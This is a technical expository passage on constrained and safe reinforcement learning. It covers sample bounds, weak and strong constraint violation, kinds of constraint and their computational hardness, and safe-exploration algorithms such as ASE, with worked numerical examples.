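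This does not show that the first limit adds few samples, or that learning needs few overall. The tests used grids of 9 and 25 squares with four actions, on which an agent had to reach a goal while making few moves to the right or staying off a bad square. Both algorithms reached the optimal value. For the smaller grid, with episodes of ten steps, $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\delta=0.05$, the sample-size formula requires about 26 billion samples. If a learner succeeds with far fewer, that is encouraging, but the evidence comes from the experiment rather than the theorem.

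A hundred states is also a very small system, equivalent to two sensors with ten readings each. Thirty on-off sensors have about a billion states. With ten actions, the relaxed count is then $10^{16}$, and the fast simulator would need about 320 years to generate that many samples.

The simulator must also be accurate, not just fast. Under strict feasibility with $\zeta=1$, the learner must estimate the expected cost to within 0.01 on a scale of 100, or one part in ten thousand. More samples reduce random error but not the simulator's own errors. If the simulator's physics gets the cost wrong by a tenth of a per cent, the learner can take all $10^{13}$ samples and still return a policy that breaks the limit on the real machine. Few engineers could guarantee that a model of a power grid or a radio network is that accurate.

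The claim therefore holds only for systems with a few hundred states, a fast and accurate simulator, and either some tolerance for small violations or a policy that stays far below the limit. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues are more careful at the end of their paper than in the abstract. They warn that a policy is only as good as the environment it was trained in, and that practical success can't be claimed until the right application has been chosen with "excellent domain knowledge".

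## Which kinds of constraint do the theorems cover?

All the sample bounds in the previous section apply to one kind of constraint, a limit on the expected total cost of a run. Because this limits only an average, a policy can satisfy it and still behave in ways most people would call unsafe. Other kinds of constraint exclude such behaviour, but several make planning much harder, even when every transition probability is known.

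### What a limit on the average allows

Suppose the cost measures damage and the limit on expected cost is 1 unit per run. One policy does exactly 1 unit of damage every time. Another does no damage in 999 runs out of 1,000 and 1,000 units in the remaining one. Both have an expected cost of 1, so both satisfy the constraint.

The limit on expected cost restricts rare disasters to some extent. If costs can't be negative, a policy with an expected cost of at most $b$ reaches a total of $x$ or more in at most a fraction $b/x$ of its runs (Markov's inequality). With $b=1$, at most one run in 1,000 can cost 1,000 or more. To guarantee at most one run in a million with this inequality, the user would have to lower the limit to 0.001, which would also rule out a harmless policy that costs 1 every time.

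If one loss of 1,000 units is worse than a thousand losses of 1 unit, the user can assign the large loss a higher cost. With a cost of a million, a limit of 1 on expected cost allows the accident in at most one run in a million. This works well when the disaster is a single event that can be given its own cost. It works less well when damage builds up over many steps, because a CMDP adds up the costs of single steps and can't add a penalty for a large total unless the state includes the running total. The learner also has to estimate a one-in-a-million probability, which takes millions of observations of the situation in which the accident can happen.

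Risk measures deal with the tail directly. For example, the conditional value at risk at 1% is the average cost of the worst 1% of runs. It is 1 for the steady policy and 100 for the other policy, because a tenth of the other policy's worst 1% of runs cost 1,000 and the rest cost nothing.

Mixture policies raise a similar problem, because a mixture can meet a limit that some of its policies exceed. Suppose a manufacturer installs the best mixture, again with $b=4$, in 1,000 pumps, and each pump draws its policy once. About 177 pumps draw always-fast, which has an expected cost of 8.18, and stay hot from their first hot step on. The rest draw the cautious policy, and the average expected cost over all the pumps is 4, which meets the limit.

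### When safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

An online learner uses a new policy in each episode, so theorists need a way to add up its violations over $K$ episodes. Liu and colleagues use

$$\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V_c^{\pi_k}-b\right)\right)_+,$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. They take the positive part after summing, so an episode below the limit offsets one above it. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, call such offsetting "error cancellations" and contrast this kind of total with one that takes the positive part first:

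$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V_c^{\pi_k}-b\right)_+.$$

Later papers call the first total weak violation and the second strong violation. Suppose the pump learner runs 1,000 episodes, using always-fast in 177 of them and the cautious policy in the rest. Its weak violation is about zero, because the unused allowance in the cautious episodes offsets the excess in the always-fast ones. Its strong violation is $177\times4.18$, or about 740. Reward differences also cancel, because always-fast earns more than the best permitted policy and the cautious policy earns less. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that both weak totals can be zero even if the learner is unsafe in every second episode.

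Primal-dual methods do behave this way. In the pump example of the previous section, the multiplier settled near 0.61 and the policy kept switching between always-fast and cautious. Müller and colleagues attribute the cancellations to such oscillations, in which the average of the policies converges but the individual policies may not. Weak violation is the relevant measure for a learner that returns a mixture of all its policies, because the mixture's expected cost is the average over the episodes. However, it gives little evidence of how the learner behaved in individual episodes.

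Efroni and colleagues proved that a learner which solves a new linear program in every episode has a strong violation that grows only as $\sqrt K$. For their primal-dual learners, which need less computation, they could bound only the weak violation, and they left open whether a stronger guarantee was possible. Müller and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee by adding a bonus for randomness in the policy and a quadratic term in the multiplier, which together damp the oscillations.

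However, the rates differ greatly. According to the comparison in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026), the strong violation of Müller and colleagues' method grows as $K^{0.93}$, so the bound on the average excess per episode shrinks as $K^{-0.07}$. Halving that bound takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many when the total violation grows as $\sqrt K$. Müller and colleagues' result settled the question of principle, but a guarantee that improves so slowly is of little practical use.

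Zuo and colleagues' algorithm keeps the strong violation nearly constant, however long learning goes on. It tightens the limit by a safety margin that starts large and shrinks as data accumulate. In exchange, its reward approaches the optimum slowly. The bound on the total shortfall grows as $K^{5/6}$, so halving the bound on the average shortfall takes 64 times as many episodes. The algorithm also takes the Slater constant as an input, to set the range of the multiplier.

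Damping also makes the learner's latest policy converge by itself, so a user can deploy that one policy instead of a mixture. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes this property of the deployed policy from strong violation, which concerns every episode of learning.

Strong violation is still a sum of expected costs. With $b=1$, the policy that does 1,000 units of damage in one run out of 1,000 adds nothing to it. Zuo and colleagues motivate the measure with automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches can do irreversible harm. The measure would detect only policies that are too dangerous on average, so it would miss a rare severe breach by a policy whose average is acceptable.

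### Limits on single steps and single runs

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven kinds of constraint. In the table, $c_h$ is the cost at step $h$, and "almost surely" means with probability 1.

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Expected total | The average total cost is at most $b$ |
| Expected unsafe visits | The average number of steps in unsafe states is at most $b$ |
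| Joint chance | The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most $b$ |
| Expected cost per step | The average of $c_h$ is at most $b_h$ at every step |
| Almost-sure total | The total cost is at most $b$, almost surely |
| Almost-sure per step, fixed limit | $c_h\le b$ at every step, almost surely |
| Almost-sure per step, changing limit | $c_h\le b_h$ at every step, almost surely |

The cautious pump policy satisfies a limit of 4 on the expected total cost but breaks the same limit when it must hold almost surely. Its expected cost is 3.10, but if the pump heats up at every opportunity, the discounted cost passes 4 at the ninth hot step. The chance of nine such heatings in a row is 1 in 512.

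Some of these constraints are equivalent to a limit on expected total cost. For example, if the cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, the expected total cost is the expected number of unsafe visits, so the sample bounds from the previous section apply to a limit on that number.

Replacing a chance constraint with the same limit on the expected number of unsafe steps can rule out policies that satisfy the original constraint. A run that enters an unsafe state spends at least one step there, so the probability of entering can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Any policy that meets the substitute constraint therefore meets the chance constraint too. But suppose a policy enters an unsafe state in 1% of runs and then stays there for 50 steps. It meets a chance limit of 0.01, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, which is 50 times the limit. If it still stayed for 50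 steps each time, it would meet the substitute constraint only by entering in no more than one run in 5,000.

The planner can avoid this loss by adding a flag to the state that records whether the run has already been unsafe, and assigning a cost of 1 to the first unsafe entry only. The expected total cost then equals the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, but this doubles the number of states. A limit on the probability that the total cost exceeds some budget is harder, because the planner would need to track the running total.

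Wachi and colleagues also track the running total to convert an almost-sure limit on total cost into an almost-sure limit at each step, equal to the remaining budget. If the budget is 4 and the first step costs 1, the second step may cost at most 3. (With discounting, the remaining budget is also divided by $\gamma$ at every step.) Because costs are never negative, a run stays within the total budget exactly when every step stays within the remaining budget. But tracking the total adds a variable to the state, which can multiply the number of states many times over.

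Wachi and colleagues give a similar conversion from a limit on expected total cost to limits on the expected cost of each step. These per-step limits depend on the policy, so they can't be fixed in advance. Suppose a run has two steps and a total limit of 1. One policy incurs a cost of 1 on the first step and 0 on the second, and another does the reverse. The total limit permits both policies. Per-step limits that permit both must be at least 1 on each step, but then they also permit a policy with a total cost of 2. Limits of 0.5 on each step would keep the total within 1 but exclude both of the original policies.

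The survey recommends choosing a constraint by the level of safety the problem requires, since almost-sure constraints usually reduce the reward. It also notes that algorithms in widely used software libraries mostly handle expected or almost-sure totals.

Almost-sure constraints pose another problem when the learner starts from data, because no finite sample can prove that an event has probability zero. If an action causes a disaster with probability 1 in 1,000, a learner that tries it 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing one. An almost-sure guarantee therefore depends on prior knowledge of which costs are possible.

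### The linear program for expected cost

When the transition probabilities are known, the standard CMDP is easy to solve. Backward induction, which solves ordinary MDPs, fails because the right action in one state depends on how much of the allowance the policy uses in others. The linear program mentioned in the previous section chooses frequencies instead of actions. Let $q_h(s,a)$ be the probability that the system is in state $s$ at step $h$ and the policy takes action $a$. Efroni and colleagues review this program, which in the notation used here is

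$$\max_{q\ge0}\ \sum_{h,s,a}q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{h,s,a}q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a)\le b,$$

$$d_1(s)=\mu(s),\qquad d_{h+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a}P_h(s'|s,a)\,q_h(s,a)\quad(h<H).$$

Here $d_h(s)=\sum_a q_h(s,a)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at step $h$, and $\mu$ is the distribution of the starting state. The equations in the second line ensure that the probability of being in a state equals the probability of arriving there, so that the frequencies belong to some real policy. That policy takes action $a$ with probability

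$$\pi_h(a|s)=\frac{q_h(s,a)}{d_h(s)}.$$

Each further limit adds one inequality to the linear program. With 100 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, the program has 100,000 unknown frequencies. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, but Efroni and colleagues expect the computation to become impractical for very large state spaces.

In the discounted version of the pump problem, a run has 10 steps when weighted by the discount factor, and $b=4$ allows at most 4 of them to be hot. In the best solution, the pump runs fast in all 6 cool steps and in 1.44 of the 4 hot steps, and slow in the other 2.56. This fits the dynamics, because half the cool fast steps and all the hot fast steps lead to a hot step: $0.9\times(0.5\times6+1.44)\approx4$. The total reward is 7.44, the same as for the mixture.

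The solution translates into a single policy that always runs fast when cool and runs fast with probability $1.44/4=0.36$ when hot. This is a better way to equip 1,000 pumps than a mixture, because every pump now has an expected cost of 4 and a hot spell lasts 1.6 steps on average. The same conversion works for any mixture, because an average of valid frequencies is also valid. But it requires the transition probabilities. If the learner only has estimates of them, the new policy matches the mixture exactly in the estimated model and only approximately in the real environment.

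The pump's policy randomises in one state, which is typical. With a single limit, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, and each further limit adds at most one more.

### Why a limit on every run is harder

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study constraints that require the accumulated cost to stay within the budget throughout a run, almost surely. If costs can't be negative, this is the same as an almost-sure limit on the total. The two differ when some steps have negative costs. For example, a car that will refuel at the next town still needs enough petrol to get there, so its fuel use has to stay within the tank's capacity at every moment. They prove that optimal policies under expected or chance constraints can exceed an anytime limit by arbitrarily large amounts.

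A policy for an anytime constraint also needs memory. Suppose the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, the second offers a reward of 100 at a cost of 1, and the budget is 1. A policy that tracks the first cost can take the reward whenever that cost was 0, and earns 50 on average. A policy that depends only on the current state earns nothing, because it can't take the reward without sometimes exceeding the budget.

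Finding the best policy is hard even without randomness. For example, a machine receives three job offers in turn and accepts or declines each. The first job earns 7 and costs 6, and the other two each earn 5 and cost 5. The budget is 10. This is a CMDP with one state and two actions.

Under an expected limit, the best policy accepts the first job, accepts the second with probability 0.8 and declines the third. Its expected cost is 10 and its expected reward is 11, but in 80% of runs its cost is 11, which is over budget. Under an anytime limit, the machine can accept only whole jobs that together fit the budget, and the best choice is the second and third, for a reward of 10. This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. The number of possible combinations doubles with each added job, from eight for three jobs to more than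 $10^{18}$ for sixty.

Because anytime constraints include the knapsack problem, McMahan and Zhu prove that finding an optimal policy is NP-complete even with one state, two actions and whole-number costs. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of them. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as these. Randomising doesn't help, because for every random policy that respects an anytime limit, there is a deterministic one with memory that earns at least as much.

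With two or more anytime constraints, it is NP-hard to find any policy that satisfies them, so accepting less reward does not make the problem easier. For example, suppose each job must go to one of two machines, and each machine has a budget of exactly half the total cost. A policy can satisfy both budgets only if the jobs split into two groups of equal cost, and deciding whether such a split exists is a well-known NP-complete problem.

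Anytime problems are also sensitive to small errors. If the budget in the three-job example falls from 10 to 9.9, the best reward drops from 10 to 7 under an anytime limit, but only from 11 to 10.9 under an expected limit. A learner with slightly wrong cost estimates can therefore lose a large share of the reward, whereas in the standard CMDP the loss shrinks in proportion to the error.

### Giving up a little budget or a little reward

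The hardness results concern exact solutions in the worst case. McMahan and Zhu show that the difficulty comes largely from costs with many digits. Their method adds the accumulated cost to the state and removes every action that could break the budget, which leaves an ordinary MDP. If a car has a 50-litre tank and measures fuel in whole litres, each original state becomes at most 51 new ones. But with arbitrary decimal costs, the number of possible totals can double at every step. In a test with such costs and 15 steps, the exact method took about a minute.

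To keep the number of cost totals small, the method rounds each cost down to a multiple of $\varepsilon/H$. Each step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon/H$, so over $H$ steps the policy can exceed the budget by at most $\varepsilon$. The policy collects at least as much reward as the best policy that respects the budget, since rounding down never excludes a permitted policy. With a tolerance of 10% of the budget, the method solved 100-step problems in about two seconds. It runs in polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed and the largest possible cost isn't too large. The same approach gives a polynomial sample bound for a learner that doesn't know the environment but has an upper bound on the cost of a step.

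A user who must not exceed the budget at all can run this method with the budget lowered by $\varepsilon$. But this can greatly reduce the reward because of the jumps described above. In the example with three jobs, lowering the budget by 0.1 loses three tenths of the reward.

McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives an algorithm that meets the budget constraint exactly and loses at most $\varepsilon$ of the reward. It computes the lowest cost at which a policy can earn at least a given amount. For the three jobs, earning 7 costs at least 6, earning 10 costs at least 10, and earning 12 costs at least 11. The answer is the largest amount whose lowest cost fits the budget, which is 10. To keep the list of amounts short, the algorithm rounds the rewards but not the costs, so rounding can reduce the reward but can't break the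 limit.

Random transitions complicate this. An action can lead to several states, and the policy has to plan how much it will earn from each so that the average is high enough. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of next states. McMahan's algorithm goes through the next states one at a time and rounds the running total, much as standard approximation methods for the knapsack problem do with items.

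McMahan's method also approximates the best deterministic policy under an expected limit in polynomial time. Whether this was possible had been an open question for nearly 25 years. Some users want a deterministic policy because they don't want, for example, a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Without randomisation, the linear program no longer applies and the problem is NP-hard. McMahan also extends the method to random costs and to discounted problems that run for ever. With several limits, the method works only if any two lists of costs can be ranked, which excludes the usual case of a separate budget for each cost.

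| Problem, with a known model | Exact solution | What a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Expected limits, random policies | polynomial | the optimum, with any number of limits |
| One expected limit, deterministic policies | NP-hard | the exact budget and a reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best |
| One anytime limit | NP-complete | either the full reward with the budget exceeded by up to $\varepsilon$, or the exact budget with a reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best |
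| Two or more anytime limits | NP-hard even to satisfy | the full reward with each budget exceeded by up to $\varepsilon$, for a fixed number of limits |

The approximation results don't contradict the hardness results, because each approximation relaxes something that the hardness proofs hold fixed. With one anytime limit, the user can relax either the budget or the reward, but with two or more, only relaxing the budgets helps. McMahan's method doesn't help with chance constraints, and he cites a proof that no efficient approximation exists for them in general.

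Here again, a polynomial running time can be impractical. McMahan's bound on the running time grows as $H^7S^5A/\varepsilon^3$ when rewards are at most 1 per step. With 100 steps, 100 states, 10 actions and $\varepsilon=1$, that is $10^{25}$ operations before constants, far too many to run, although he notes that a different way of rounding improves the running time quadratically. McMahan and Zhu's rounding of costs looks more practical, at least when there is one constraint and the user can tolerate a small overrun.

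### Does the cost measure the harm?

Each of these constraints limits a number, and the guarantees are about that number. Liu and colleagues assume that the learner knows the cost of every action in every state. Efroni and colleagues assume that it sees only noisy samples of these costs, and Zuo and colleagues allow the limit itself to be noisy too, but in both cases the samples are correct on average. None of the theorems covers a cost function that is systematically wrong, whether an engineer wrote it or a program learned it from examples.

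A small error in the cost function has a bounded effect. If the function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step, the total over 100 steps is wrong by at most 1, and the user can lower the limit by 1 to compensate. More data would not reduce this error, just as it would not reduce a simulator's errors.

The structure of the cost function can also be wrong. A CMDP adds up costs that depend on the current state and action. If a casing cracks only after three hot steps in a row, no fixed cost per hot step describes the damage correctly. The designer has to add the number of consecutive hot steps to the state, or use another kind of constraint. Wachi and colleagues mention researchers who write safety rules as logical formulas about the order of events.

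Larger errors are more dangerous when they are concentrated in particular actions, because the learner maximizes reward subject to the recorded cost. Suppose the pump's temperature sensor works only while the pump runs slowly, so that hot fast steps go unrecorded. Always-fast then has a recorded cost of zero and the highest possible reward. Every algorithm described so far would return it as the best permitted policy, although its true cost is 8.18 and the limit is 4. Checking the sensor against past records might not reveal the fault. If the operators have always followed the cautious policy, the pump has never run fast while hot, so every hot step in their records has the correct cost.

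## Can a learner obey the constraint while it is still learning?

A learner can obey a constraint throughout training, which theorists call safe exploration, but only if it starts with reliable knowledge about its environment. The sample bounds described so far do not guarantee safe exploration, because they concern only the final policy or an average over all episodes.

Such a guarantee hardly restricts training. In the earlier example with 100 states and episodes of 100 steps, Liu and colleagues' relaxed bound of a billion episodes lets the average cost exceed the limit by 1, so the total excess can reach a billion. Since no episode can cost more than 100, the learner could follow the most dangerous possible policy in ten million episodes and the theorem would still hold. This would waste only computing time in a simulator, but it could mean ten million crashes on a road.

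### Why the first step needs prior knowledge

Suppose a machine has two buttons, one of which destroys it, and a learner must press one with no data about which is safe. If it presses the left button with probability $p$, it destroys the machine with probability $p$ if the left button is the bad one and $1-p$ if the right one is. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, so no algorithm can guarantee better than even odds of keeping the machine intact in both cases. With ten buttons of which only one is safe, the worst-case probability of destroying it is at least 90%.

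*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) points out that a learner needs two things to stay safe while it explores. It needs to know some safe states and actions at the start, or it has no acceptable first move. It also needs some regularity in the environment, or it cannot infer from the places it has visited whether any other place is safe, and so could never leave its starting area.

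How much the learner needs to know beforehand depends on the constraint. For a limit on expected total cost, knowing one safe policy can be enough. Suppose the pump's operator knows that the cautious policy costs 3.10 on average, against a limit of 4, and that no policy can cost more than 10. At the start of each run, the learner can choose any policy it likes with probability 0.13 and the cautious policy otherwise. The expected cost is then at most $0.13\times10+0.87\times3.10\approx4$, however bad the new policy is.

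As data accumulate, the learner can rule out the worst possibilities and give new policies more weight. It does so by being pessimistic about cost, accepting a policy only if it meets the limit in every model consistent with the data. This reverses the optimism about cost described earlier, but the learner can stay optimistic about reward. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, credit Bura and colleagues (2022) with an algorithm that combines optimism and pessimism to guarantee both safety and near-optimality in small tabular problems.

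The coin toss works only because the constraint limits an average. The pump may do the most harmful thing possible in 13% of its runs. If a single wrong action could kill someone, the constraint has to hold at every step, and any positive probability of taking that action violates it. The learner then needs a way to judge an action before trying it.

### A way back home

Theorems about exploration often assume ergodicity, which means that every state can be reached from every other state under some policy, so every mistake can be repaired. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. For example, a model helicopter cannot recover by itself from a crash.

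They define safety as the ability to return. Someone may recall the helicopter at a random moment, perhaps because its fuel is running low. An exploration policy is safe at level 0.95 if some return policy then brings the helicopter home with probability at least 0.95.

The prior knowledge in this approach is a belief, a probability distribution over the possible dynamics. The belief usually has to link states, so that what happens in one is evidence about others. According to Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Moldovan and Abbeel assume the learner knows a function that computes a state's dynamics from its observable features.

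Some simpler definitions of safety fail, such as requiring only that a safe way back exist. The learner also has to know which way is safe. For example, a valley might have an upper and a lower path out, one of which ends in a crevasse. A rover that can't tell which path is safe should not enter the valley, even though a safe return exists.

The learner also cannot rely on average probabilities when planning. Suppose an action either always leads home or never does, and the learner considers both equally likely. Averaging gives each attempt a 50% chance of success, so repeated attempts would eventually succeed with probability 1. But there is actually a 50% chance that the learner never gets home.

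Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy reaches a given safety level is NP-hard in general. They therefore replace the return probability with a lower bound that is easy to compute. Their planner uses the average model but subtracts a penalty each time it relies on an uncertain transition. In the last example, the penalty of 0.5 per attempt lowers the estimated probability of getting home from 1 to 0, while the true value is 0.5.

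With this bound, the planner first solves an ordinary MDP to find the best return policy. It then solves a CMDP in which the learner explores as much as it can while the bound stays above the required level. The resulting policy is safe whenever the belief is right, but the penalty can exclude some safe policies, so the learner may explore less than it could. In simulations, including one of Martian terrain, the method explored better than methods without a safety constraint, which tend to get stuck.

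### Inferring safety from nearby states

Wachi and Sui replace the belief with an assumption of smoothness. Each state $s$ has a safety value $g(s)$, such as how level the ground is, which must stay at or above a threshold $h$ at every step. The learner doesn't know $g$ but knows some safe starting states. It also knows that $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If $l(s')$ is a lower bound on the safety value of a state $s'$ that it has already certified, another state $s$ is safe whenever

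$$l(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h,$$

where $d$ is the distance between them. With a threshold of 0.5, a lower bound of 0.8 and $L=0.1$ per metre, one certified position makes everything within 3 metres safe.

The lower bounds come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses noisy measurements of a function to predict its value at nearby points, with an error margin for each prediction. As the learner takes more measurements, the margins shrink and the certified region grows.

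A safe state can still be a bad place to go if unsafe states surround it. The learner therefore moves to a state only if it can get there from the certified region and return through safe states. It first enlarges the certified region and then maximises reward inside it. Wachi and Sui prove that, with high probability, the learner stays safe and its final policy is near-optimal.

The user has to supply $L$ and may set it too low or too high. The safety value drops suddenly at a hidden crevasse, so a rover that relies on $L=0.1$ would certify ground that cannot support it. If the user cautiously sets $L=1$, the same measurement certifies only positions within 30 centimetres. On a map with one-metre cells, no neighbouring cell qualifies, and the rover never moves. The theorem also assumes deterministic transitions, so it doesn't cover a rover whose wheels sometimes slip.

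### Practising on a lower rope

Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter's algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), handles unknown and random dynamics. Their guiding example is a tightrope walker who must cross between two tall buildings and first practises on a similar rope near the ground.

Negative rewards mark dangerous actions. The learner knows all rewards from the start, but it doesn't know where its actions lead. For example, a walker who has just lost balance has not yet taken an action with a negative reward, but soon every available action will have one.

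Roderick and colleagues call an algorithm Safe-PAC-MDP if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, two things hold:

- $R(s_t,a_t)\ge0$ at every step $t$, which means that the learner never takes a dangerous action.
- The number of steps at which $V^{\mathcal A}(p_t)<V^{\pi^*_{\text{safe}}}(p_t)-\varepsilon$ stays below a polynomial in $S$, $A$, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, $1/(1-\gamma)$, $1/\tau$ and $H_{\text{com}}$.

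Here $p_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $V^{\mathcal A}$ is the value of the learner's behaviour from then on, and $\pi^*_{\text{safe}}$ is the best policy that stays safe and can always return to the starting area. The constants $\tau$ and $H_{\text{com}}$ come from the assumptions below.

The first condition covers an entire endless run, which makes it far stronger than a separate guarantee for each step. If each step were safe with probability 0.9999, independently of the others, the learner would have a 63% chance of taking at least one dangerous action in 10,000 steps, and would be certain to take one eventually.

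### How the safe set grows

A safe set is a collection of state-action pairs that are not dangerous and that lead only to states with an action in the set. A learner that picks only these actions can continue forever without danger. ASE starts with such a set and enlarges it.

1. The learner tries an action inside the set many times, estimates the probability of each next state and computes an error margin for the estimate.
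2. It transfers the estimate to similar actions that it has never tried. For this, the user supplies two functions. One matches each next state on the practice rope to the corresponding state on the high rope. The other, $\Delta$, limits how far the two sets of probabilities can differ in total. The margin for the untried action is the margin for the practised one plus $\Delta$.
3. Once the transferred margin is below $\tau/2$, where $\tau$ is the smallest transition probability above zero, the learner knows exactly which next states are possible. A state that never appears in the estimate has a true probability below $\tau/2$, and the only such probability is zero.
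4. The learner collects all harmless actions with margins this small. It removes those that it can't reach from the safe set, those that offer no way back, and those that might lead to a state with no safe action left. Since each removal can affect other actions, it repeats these checks until nothing changes, and then adds the remaining actions to the set.

The learner enlarges the safe set only where the task calls for it. It computes an optimistic policy for the task and follows it once every state and action on the policy's path is in the safe set. Until then, it searches outwards from the points where the path leaves the set, looking for possible ways back. It then practises actions inside the set that resemble the uncertain ones. If nothing it can practise would help, it marks that exit as unsafe and plans a different path.

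### Five assumptions and the reasons for them

The first assumption is that the learner starts with a known safe set. The second is that it can move freely within that set, because otherwise it could get stuck before it has practised what it needs to.

The second assumption is that the learner can travel between any two states in the largest region it could ever certify. This region contains every action from which some harmless path leads back to the initial set with certainty. Roderick and colleagues justify requiring a way back by pointing to what they call safe islands, regions where the learner can stay safely but from which it knows no safe exit.

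If an island has no exit, the learner loses nothing more by staying, because even the best safe policy would have to stay. But a safe learner can also get stuck on an island that has a safe exit, if nothing on the island resembles the way out and it therefore can't verify that the exit is safe. An ordinary PAC-MDP learner would try the exit. A safe learner has to stay, and if the rewards lie elsewhere, it acts badly forever. ASE therefore never enters a region before it has established a way back. This means the benchmark policy can't make one-way trips either, so if a rover's most valuable site lies at the bottom of a slope too steep to climb, the theorem doesn't count the missed reward as a loss.

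Third, travel between states has to be reasonably fast. Within any region where the learner can move freely, some policy must reach any chosen state within $H_{\text{com}}$ steps with probability at least a half, and $H_{\text{com}}$ must be polynomial in $S$ and $A$. Ordinary PAC-MDP learners don't need this condition because they can try an action wherever they find it, whereas ASE has to travel to a state where it can safely try a similar action, and then return.

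Roderick and colleagues argue that only contrived examples violate this assumption, such as a corridor in which every action moves the learner forwards or backwards with equal probability. But that corridor satisfies the assumption, because the time to reach the end grows only as the square of its length. The assumption does fail if backward moves are more likely. If 75% of moves are backward, crossing a corridor just 20 steps long takes about ten billion moves on average.

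Fourth, the learner must know a lower bound $\tau$ on every nonzero transition probability, so that a finite number of trials can rule out a disastrous outcome. With $\tau=0.1$, the chance that 130 trials miss a given possible outcome is about one in a million. Such a bound always exists in a finite MDP, but the user has to know it. If the user sets $\tau=0.1$ but a gust of wind throws the walker off once in 1,000 steps, the learner may certify a step that will eventually be fatal.

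The fifth assumption is the most demanding. For any safe set the learner might have reached, and any action at its edge that belongs to the certifiable region, every action on some path back from there must resemble an action already in the safe set, with $\Delta\le\tau/4$. The learner can then always learn what it needs to know next by trying similar actions within the safe set. Without this assumption, the safe set could stop growing too early and leave the learner with a poor policy for ever. Roderick and colleagues note that several earlier methods did not need the assumption because they did not aim for PAC-MDP optimality.

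### The theorem and its numbers

Under these assumptions, ASE is Safe-PAC-MDP. Without constants, the bound on the number of steps with substantially suboptimal behaviour is

$$\frac{H\,m\,SA}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\ln\frac1\delta,\qquad m=\frac{S+\ln(SA/\tilde\varepsilon)}{\tilde\varepsilon^2},$$

where

$$H=\max\left\{H_{\text{com}}\ln H_{\text{com}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\right\},\qquad \tilde\varepsilon=\min\left\{\tau,\ \varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2,\ \frac1{H^2}\right\}.$$

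With 100 states, 4 actions, $\gamma=0.95$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$, $\tau=0.1$ and $H_{\text{com}}=50$, the horizon $H$ is 196, set by the travel time because it exceeds the discounting horizon. This makes $1/H^2$, about 0.000026, the smallest of the three numbers in $\tilde\varepsilon$, and $m$ is about $1.7\times10^{11}$ trials per action. The bound is about $8\times10^{18}$ steps, or 250,000 years at a million steps per second.

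Travel time has the largest effect on the bound. Doubling $H_{\text{com}}$ to 100 multiplies the bound by more than 70, while lowering $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.0001 doesn't change it.

Roderick and colleagues say that they did not intend the bound to be tight, and that it doesn't reflect the savings from exploring only towards the goal. They aimed to show that an algorithm can be both safe and PAC-MDP. Certifying an action also takes far less data than $m$. In this example, about 84,000 trials of an exactly analogous action are enough, based on the algorithm's formula for error margins.

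The enormous number also applies only to the second half of the guarantee, which limits how long the learner may earn too little reward. If the assumptions hold, the learner is safe from its first step.

### What the ASE experiments found

The first test environment was a grid with a central island of $7\times7$ safe cells and four surrounding islands of $5\times5$ cells, separated by strips of dangerous cells one cell wide. The learner could walk one cell or jump two, but 60% of the time it slipped to one side of its target. Its initial safe set covered the central island except the corners, and it could treat the same action as identical in any two cells within five steps of each other. The second environment was a platform game in which the height of a jump depended on whether the player stood on concrete, ice or sand.

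Roderick and colleagues found no existing algorithm with both guarantees in unknown random environments, so they built safe versions of standard ones by restricting them to ASE's safe set. They also ran the originals. R-Max explores everything, MBIE (Model-Based Interval Estimation) explores only where it might find a better policy, and $\varepsilon$-greedy mixes random actions into the best policy found so far. All of them could use the analogies. The table gives the average number of unsafe states each reached.

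| Algorithm | Grid world | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| ASE and the other safe versions | 0 | 0 |
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-Max | 5,016 | 542 |
| $\varepsilon$-greedy | 915 | 768 |

Among the safe algorithms, ASE took by far the fewest suboptimal steps before it settled on a good policy. MBIE is the most informative comparison because it also explores selectively, yet it reached more than 80 unsafe states in each environment. A simulation can be restarted after each of these failures, but a single fall could kill a real tightrope walker. The experiments do not test what happens when the prior knowledge is wrong. In the grid world, for example, the same movement rules applied everywhere, so the analogies were correct by design.

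### From grids to cars and drones

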